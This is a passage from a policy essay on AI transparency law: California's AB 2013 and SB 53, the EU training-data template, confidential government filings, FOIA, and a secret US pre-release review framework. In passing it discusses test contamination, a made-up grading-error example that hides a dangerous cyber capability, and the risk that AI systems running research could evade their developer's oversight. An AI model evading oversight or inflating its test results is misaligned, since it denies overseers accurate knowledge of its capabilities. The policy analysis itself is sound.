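The Chamber of Progress objected that the bill could reveal "important business information and strategies". It also complained that the words "but not be limited to" before the list left companies unsure what else they had to publish. Those words are still in the statute. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "high-level summary" to amendments that addressed concerns about feasibility, vague definitions and trade secrets. The bill had previously asked for "a description".

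According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law has no trade-secret provisions and no compliance mechanism. The law's loose wording is therefore the main protection it gives trade secrets.

### What other developers wrote

Statements under AB 2013 vary widely in length and detail. Google's is about as brief as OpenAI's, though it covers all of Google's generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three. It includes some information on how the company acquires and processes data, and Anthropic tries to address every required item. QuillBot, which sells writing software, wrote its statement on *AI Models and Training Data* as answers to questions, such as how much data the company uses and how it acquired that data.

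Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, aggregate consumer information and personal information, and says it uses the copyrighted material under license or "pursuant to law". Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three large companies' statements is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to lead developers to change how they train models.

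The first statements may also set the standard for later ones. Goodwin thinks many developers were waiting to see what the largest companies would post and will probably follow them. The trade publication PYMNTS likewise expected compliance to settle on broad descriptions that omit details of particular datasets (*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026).

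The variation shows that the standard leaves each company a good deal of choice, but not why a company left something out. Anthropic may have had fewer secrets in its data than Google, or its lawyers may have been more cautious.

### The EU's template

The European Union gives companies less room to choose. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies a form to fill in. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how one large developer filled it in:

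| Kind of data | What the template asks for | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are licenses, and for which types of content | Ticked an added box, "Other", and described broad partnerships |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public; otherwise a general description | No names; "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
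| Websites the company crawled | Crawler, its behavior, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot, its behavior and dates, and types of site; no domain names |
| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialized models |
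| Total size | One of three ranges for each type of content | The top range for text, images, audio and video |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Smaller companies only need to list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission says it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights. It wanted to protect confidential information about data sources and about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers therefore do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mix their sources. The size ranges are also very wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top one has no upper limit.

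The list of domain names is probably the most commercially sensitive item in the template, because it could reveal the kind of unusual source that xAI wants to keep secret. OpenAI wrote only that its main crawled sources include research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. The template's instructions call for a list of domain names, but the Commission's notice also describes the requirement as a summary in "narrative form", so OpenAI could argue that its answer is enough.

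The AI Office can order corrections, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

OpenAI wrote seven pages about one model for the EU and about 250 words about all its systems for California. The EU summary identifies Common Crawl, GPTBot and the models that produced synthetic data, none of which appear in the California statement. OpenAI evidently did not need to keep those facts secret, since it disclosed them in response to the specific questions on the EU form but not under California's vague standard.

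Even a detailed form leaves questions that an outsider can't answer. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU summary it dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The two dates may refer to different things, such as the age of the web pages and when OpenAI obtained them. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also use the same passage on smaller public datasets, so a reader can't tell from it whether anything changed between models.

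Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They devised 242 measures for scoring summaries on qualities including clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Readers can judge clarity and completeness from the summary alone, but they usually need access to the data to judge correctness.

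### What people can do with a summary

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in data-transparency laws: between a law's aims and the information it requires, between its requirements and their enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in what companies do.

Different aims call for different amounts of access:

| What someone wants to know | The least they need | Do AB 2013 and the EU template require it? |
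|---|---|---|
| Does this product use personal data? | A description of the datasets | Yes, in general terms |
| Did the developer train on my book or my photograph? | A yes-or-no answer about that item | No |
| Does the data represent people like me? | A large random sample, or all of the data | No |

Testing a model is a poor substitute for access to its training data. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the book wasn't in the training data. Models can also reproduce passages that weren't in their training data.

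A service that told authors whether a particular item was in the training data would help them more than any summary could. Shen and colleagues warn that it would be expensive and might expose a developer's methods, since a rival could submit millions of items and work out the dataset's contents. The Commission recommends a narrower, voluntary version, in which rights holders can ask whether a developer scraped particular websites. If each owner could ask only about its own site, a rival would learn very little.

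Enforcement is much weaker in California than in the EU. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing that a developer copied their work. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives the books' authors evidence for a lawsuit. Some companies may therefore omit sources to avoid being sued rather than to protect a method from rivals.

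Shen and colleagues compare these laws with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

Accurate labels may still change little. If every developer trains on most of the web, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also protect themselves by listing anything that might be present. After US law required sesame labels, more products listed sesame, because companies faced less risk from over-reporting it than from omitting it. A statement that datasets "may include" copyrighted and personal data protects developers in much the same way.

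### Why vendors leave things out

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a voluntary form of 23 open-ended questions that companies complete when they sell AI systems to American local governments. They scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

Vendors explained well what their products were for. However, 22 of the 39 forms received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare products.

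Several vendors said they were protecting secrets. One said it would not want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Another expected anything it wrote to reach competitors through public-records requests. Vendors also worried that rivals could use the forms to reverse engineer their systems.

Other reasons had little to do with secrecy. Some vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Others treated the form as advertising. The study can't show how much each reason contributed, and most of the vendors interviewed were small companies filling out a voluntary form. Frontier developers know far more about their own models and face legal penalties. But they also have more valuable secrets, so their commercial motive to write vaguely is probably at least as strong.

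### Summaries of dangerous-capability tests

SB 53 requires only summaries of large developers' risk assessments. The act does not define "summary" or expressly require a developer to publish a score, the number of tests or a margin of error. Readers can compare a summarized result with the danger thresholds in the developer's framework if the developer describes both in the same terms.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office model reports that include samples of the model's answers in relevant evaluations. They publish a summarized version if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from frontier models. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the published version must still describe the results and safeguards at a high level. SB 53's duty to publish is firmer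 because it applies to every new frontier model from a large developer, whether or not publication would reduce a risk.

An invented example shows how much the level of detail matters. Suppose that a developer writes 200 tasks to test whether its model can break into computer systems without human help. It gives the model one attempt at each and decides beforehand that a success rate of 50% would make the model dangerous. The model solves 88 tasks, or 44%. If the tasks are a fair sample of the work a real attacker would do, the margin of error is:

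1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 51%. Suppose also that the grading program wrongly rejected 14 correct answers because of their formatting. The model then actually solved 102 tasks, or 51%, and crossed the threshold, but nobody at the company has noticed.

| What the developer publishes | What an expert can check | What a rival gains | What an attacker gains |
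|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks, the model's answers and the marks | Whether the marking was right, whether the tasks were realistic, and whether other models do better | A ready-made test, and the techniques that drew out the model's best performance | Working attacks |
| "It solved 88 of 200 tasks with one attempt at each: 44%, with a range of 37% to 51%. Our threshold is 50%." | The arithmetic, how close the result is, and whether one attempt was enough | A rough idea of how capable the model is | Little beyond which model to try |
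| "The model is below our threshold for cyberattacks." | Almost nothing, except by testing the model independently | Very little | Very little |

If a marking error puts a model's score just below a threshold, only an expert with the raw answers can find the error. An expert who sees only the score can still tell that a small mistake would change the conclusion, and can ask for a second test. A reader told only that the result was "below threshold" has no reason to question it.

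Publishing the score rather than only the conclusion gives readers much more information and adds little risk. Most of the danger comes from also publishing the raw answers. Doing so also makes the test unreliable, since later models may train on the tasks and score well without having become more capable. The main exception is a test like Hattingh's hypothetical one, where describing the method would give away the secret.

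Publishing a small sample is a possible compromise. If the developer published ten randomly chosen answers from the 112 marked as failures, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one was actually correct. The developer would first have to check the sample for working attacks, which might uncover the grading mistake before publication. An outside reviewer with confidential access could also find it.

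### The case for a vague standard

Defenders of AB 2013's loose wording can argue that it is the statute's only protection for secrets. The law gives developers no right to redact, so a developer with an unusual and valuable data source can keep its name secret only by describing its sources in general terms. If California defined "high-level summary" as a list of named datasets, that developer would have to reveal the source or break the law.

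Legislators also can't know in advance which facts will be valuable. The size of a dataset might be useless to rivals one year and revealing the next, and the developer is in the best position to judge. Standard forms also make it easy to compare companies. A rival with ten developers' lists of domain names could see which sources only the best model had used.

These arguments are strongest for exact sources, mixtures and methods. They do not justify being vague about facts that are already public, such as the name of a developer's web crawler, or answering a yes-or-no question with "may". The Commission's template protects many of the same secrets by specifying which answers can be general. For example, a developer has to say whether it licensed data, but not from whom.

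Vague wording also protects developers less reliably than it seems to. California's attorney general or a court could later read "high-level summary" more strictly, and developers would then have no right to redact. A law that required answers to specific questions but let developers redact genuine secrets, as SB 53 does for its own documents, would protect valuable data sources more firmly and give readers more information about everything else.

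## Reporting in confidence to government

A developer can also give officials information that it never publishes. The public version then doesn't have to satisfy experts, but this only helps if officials keep the information secure and can act on it. California receives short summaries, while the European Union can ask for almost anything. The U.S. federal government tests new models before release under rules it keeps secret.

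### What California does with its files

The internal-use summaries and incident reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. So are reports from employees who warn the authorities about their own company. Otherwise SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, treats the three differently:

| Document | Limits on who may read it | May officials pass it on? | What the public gets |
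|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risk | Only staff with a "specific need to know" | The act doesn't provide for it | Nothing |
| Incident report | None, unless it relates to internal use | Yes, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | A yearly report from 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information |
| Employee's report | None stated | Yes, to the same bodies | A separate yearly report by the attorney general |

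An exemption from public-records law lets the state refuse a journalist's request, but it does not forbid the state to release the document. The state has an express duty to limit access only for reports related to internal use. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing on an incident report, but they may still send it. Any copy sent to the federal government falls under federal records law instead.

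The act provides least for the summaries, which could matter most. A summary might reveal, for example, that an unreleased model could break into a type of controller that water utilities use, but the act does not mention sending such a summary to the federal cybersecurity agency. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the summaries, and it gives the office no power to order a developer to change anything. An official alarmed by a summary could call the company, or refer the matter to the attorney general if the company seemed to have broken the law.

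The yearly incident reports will give companies only weak anonymity, because there are so few large frontier developers that readers may guess which one had an incident, especially if journalists have already covered it. The reports will not cover the internal-use summaries, so the public won't even learn how many companies filed one.

Two other clauses could keep information from reaching the state. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then comply by following the federal rules, even if they don't require it to report to California. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that had promised a federal agency not to discuss a test could cite that clause to leave the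 test out of its California summary.

### No right to redact a filing

SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, so Martinez, in the American University Business Law Review, presumes that they cannot redact their filings to the government, even to protect a business partner's secrets. Confidentiality agreements usually allow legally required disclosures, but SB 53 also encourages voluntary ones, such as reports of incidents involving models below the legal threshold. A developer that volunteered such a report could breach its contract. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation, so it does not cover routine filings.

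Martinez advises companies to rewrite their agreements to expressly allow disclosures under SB 53, and perhaps to require notice to the partner first. That should be enough while California requires only summaries and short incident reports. The lack of a right to redact would matter much more if a state required whole assessments, but allowing redaction would defeat the purpose of filing them, which is to let someone outside the company read the original.

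### The European Union's files

The EU's AI Office receives much more, including technical documentation on request and model reports that explain why a company considers the risk acceptable. In August 2026 the Commission also requested information about security practices. John Villasenor warned the House Judiciary Committee that spies would look for a "target list", and answers to such requests come close to being one.

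Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. It is stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. SB 53 has no deletion rule, so summaries filed under it could accumulate for years.

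Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements. This would be useful for a model sold worldwide, but each additional regulator that receives the information must also keep it secure.

### What a journalist could obtain

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from others. For 45 years, most courts interpreted "confidential" narrowly. To withhold information that a company had been required to submit, an agency generally had to show that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in the future.

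The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, but left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required that disclosure would cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

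This makes a federal promise of secrecy to AI companies quite strong. Before 2019, a journalist had a reasonable chance of getting an embarrassing test result from a federal agency if its release would not have caused competitive harm. Now the agency can probably withhold the result simply because the company never shows such results to outsiders. Graves and Katyal's distinction between protecting a secret and protecting a reputation therefore matters much less once a federal agency has the document.

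Since 2016, an agency withholding information under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act has also had to foresee harm from its release, unless another law prohibits disclosure. Courts disagree about how much this requirement adds to the exemption. The exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so if federal scientists test a company's model and reach their own conclusions, the agency may need another ground for withholding them. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, punishes federal employees who reveal companies' secrets without legal authority, which gives them a personal reason to withhold information when in doubt.

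As written, EU law is less protective. Its rules on access to documents protect commercial interests "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". In 2020 the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release study reports that two drug makers wanted to keep private, because the companies had not shown specifically how publication would harm them. The Commission could argue that Article 78 of the AI Act requires a different result for AI files.

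State and EU promises of secrecy also have the side effect of letting a company that files under them later claim that it relied on them, as in *Monsanto*.

### Regulators that lost their files

Strong legal protection does not stop a thief, and hackers have broken into several regulators that held companies' confidential information:

| Regulator | What happened | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|
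| US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2016 | Hackers got into the system through which companies file documents | Earnings announcements before publication; the SEC alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million from them |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Hackers took files, and some appeared online, partly altered | Documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2024 | An intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool | Possibly chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses and their security plans; the agency found no evidence that anyone took them |
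| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found in 2025 | Hackers read officials' email for more than a year | Sensitive information about the finances of banks |

Officials also reveal secrets by accident. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission filed a court document about the grocer Whole Foods with the confidential passages covered by black boxes, but anyone could read the passages by copying them into another program.

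The chemical-plant case comes closest to the worry about AI. The law required plants to describe their weaknesses to a government agency, and an intruder got into that agency's systems even though it was responsible for cybersecurity. In the banking case, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded to the breach by sending less information to the regulator electronically. A breach can therefore reduce the information officials receive for a long time afterwards.

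Four chosen cases don't show how often regulators lose files, and AI developers lose files too. With invented numbers, suppose that a developer's own computers hold secrets worth $500 million and that thieves have a 5% chance of getting them in a given year. Suppose also that the government office is twice as easy to rob:

| Where the secrets are | Value of the secrets held | Chance of theft in a year | Expected loss |
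|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own computers | $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| A government office holding short summaries | $5 million | 10% | $0.5 million |
| A government office holding full technical files | $200 million | 10% | $20 million |

How much the file contains affects the result much more than how well it is secured. California's filings are closer to the middle row, and the EU's requests could approach the bottom one. The calculation doesn't account for stolen files that make a second theft easier, as a security plan would. To reduce that risk, officials could read the plan at the company and record only whether it was adequate.

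### Lending secrets to vetted readers

Confidential reporting also keeps information from people outside government who could put it to good use. Christopher Morten, a law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that federal regulators wrongly treat disclosure as all or nothing. He proposes that they share companies' secrets, on enforceable conditions, with selected users who have no commercial interest in them, such as academic researchers, journalists and public-interest groups. Regulators would check each user's identity and plans, forbid commercial use, limit further sharing and punish violations.

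He starts from the harm that trade-secret law exists to prevent, which is a competitor profiting from the secret. An epidemiologist who checks a drug company's trial data for side effects does not cause that harm. Privacy law already works similarly, since hospitals and agencies let researchers use patients' records under agreements they would never offer an advertiser. Medicare, for example, shares insurance claims with researchers on such terms.

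Ordinary freedom-of-information law does not let an agency share a record with selected outsiders under conditions, because a record released to one requester is normally available to everyone. A regulator would need a separate legal basis to attach conditions and to keep its employees from violating the Trade Secrets Act. In California, an agency that shows an exempt record to one member of the public generally gives up the exemption, and SB 53 restricts internal-use reports to personnel who need to know. The legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to allow conditional sharing.

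The office that receives California's summaries may not have the expertise to interpret them, and applying the proposal to AI could fix that. Three university researchers who read every company's filings might notice that two companies had measured the same danger in incompatible ways, and could publish that finding without naming either method. California's summaries may be too short for much research, but the EU's model reports would be a richer source.

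"Non-commercial" is harder to define in AI than in medicine, however. Researchers move between universities and companies, often within a year or two, and cannot forget a one-sentence idea when they do. A waiting period before they could join a developer would help, though it would discourage some of the best candidates. Vetting also addresses commercial rivals better than it addresses spies. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking a document, whether by carelessness, theft or intent, then 50 readers would leak it with a probability of:

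1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The scheme therefore suits incident reports about weaknesses the company has fixed, and test results that no longer describe its newest model. It is poorly suited to plans for protecting model weights, because even five readers may be too many.

### Telling only the government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, takes confidential reporting further than any state law, because officials receive the model itself. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the process in steps:

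1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, in consultation with other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
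4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which precedes the public release, so the process could delay a public launch by more than 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a draft from May allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump had called off signing the earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

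Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory license or clearance. It requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The order is public, but the framework that puts it into effect is secret. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it.

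#### The government's case

Tests of cyberattack ability are a good candidate for classification. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train on them, and a foreign intelligence service could infer which kinds of attack worry American officials, and perhaps which weaknesses the NSA already knows about. Thirty days of private access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before criminals have the same tool. Toner, who favors public reporting, suggested this kind of exception for cyber capabilities.

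Confidential terms may also persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, which are among their most valuable assets. Sam Altman called OpenAI's review of its Astra model "productive". The White House has argued that the tests could contain classified information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a spokesperson said that the White House would not necessarily share even unclassified material with the public.

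#### The critics' case

Critics accept most of this for the tests but not for the rules, and they doubt that the process is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* points out that in June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Competitors that saw this may not feel free to refuse a review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

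Officials with that much influence can favor their friends, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations have early access to the restricted models under no published criteria. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or acknowledge that it happened. Secret rules also give an advantage to whoever has read them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Small developers cannot plan for a threshold they don't know, so secrecy that protects large companies' information can also protect those companies from competitors.

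De Mooy's proposals would leave the NSA's tests classified but make public the categories of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and a rule that the developer may release the model when the time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power. A developer could get written reasons and appeal to another authority. The public would receive yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the decisions were, plus prompt notice of any restriction on a model. A rival government would learn very little from a statement that the NSA had reviewed nine models in an average of 22 days. The category list would reveal slightly more, though nobody would be surprised that the NSA tests whether a model can find unknown software flaws.

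#### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under FOIA on 7 August 2026 and sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may sell, without oversight by Congress or the public (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

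By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, but officials had redacted nearly all of the text, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages showed little more than that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

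The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework, the terms of participation in a related clearinghouse, the trusted partners' identities and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

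Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the withheld records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications. It did not cite Exemption 4, so it was not claiming that the document contains companies' commercial secrets.

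The claim of privilege looks like the weakest of these. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot use the protection for internal deliberation to hide the rules it applies, and it is harder to call a document internal after showing it to private companies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule. Its claim of classification is stronger, since judges rarely second-guess officials on national security. But FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and at least one paragraph in seven pages of instructions for private companies could very likely be released.

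### What has changed since October 2026

The government's own public reporting has shrunk. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the center, now called CAISSI, was still publishing nothing and had no permanent leader. According to two former officials, the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

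Some people the AP spoke to feared that the White House could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. The budget also affects what confidential access can achieve, because a government that receives a model for 30 days needs enough people to test it in that time.

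The administration has meanwhile asked companies to check themselves. Six signed a one-page accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments CNA lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings or the June order's framework.

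It is also unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release. It could also matter to the EU if any restriction covered the reports that developers must give the AI Office.

The framework is now most likely to become public through Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, whose committees can read classified documents in private. The president could still claim executive privilege, which would mean a long dispute. But a committee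 that had read the framework could tell the public whether keeping it secret was justified without releasing it, much as an outside reviewer can for a company's redactions.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer look at a practice outsiders can barely observe. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the proposal to the task force's work on the government's relationship with developers.

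Officials have a good reason to ask. If AI systems do more of the research, a company's models could improve much faster than its past releases suggest, and a safety plan written for yearly advances might not be ready. The usual formula for speeding up part of a job gives a sense of the effect. If AI does a share *p* of the research work and does it *s* times faster than people, the whole job speeds up by:

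speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of AI compared with people | Overall speed-up | Time to do a year's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | 1.4 times | 8.8 months |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 3.4 months |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times | 1.7 months |

The real effect would be smaller wherever research is limited by computing power instead of staff. Still, the figures show why a single percentage could be one of the most sensitive facts a company has. A competitor who learned it could estimate when the company's next model would arrive. A foreign government could conclude that the United States was about to pull far ahead, and speed up its own program in response.

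More detailed reports would expose more sensitive information. A list of the tasks that AI handles well and badly would show competitors what to automate next and what to avoid. Naming the systems that do the work would reveal models the company hasn't announced, and reporting the computing power set aside for them would show how much the company is investing in this approach. These details are closer to trade secrets than anything SB 53 requires, so the case for filing such reports in confidence is much stronger than it is for an ordinary safety framework.

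Companies could reduce the exposure by reporting AI's share of research work as a range, though the ranges would need to be narrower at the top. If AI works ten times as fast as people, raising its share from 10% to 20% barely changes the pace of research, but raising it from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 5 times to about 9. A wide top range would hide the change that officials most need to know about.

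California's internal-use summaries already cover some of this, because a company that lets AI systems run its research may have to assess whether those systems could evade its oversight. But the summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could hand most of its research to AI, judge that risk to be low, and file a summary that didn't mention how much faster its research was going.
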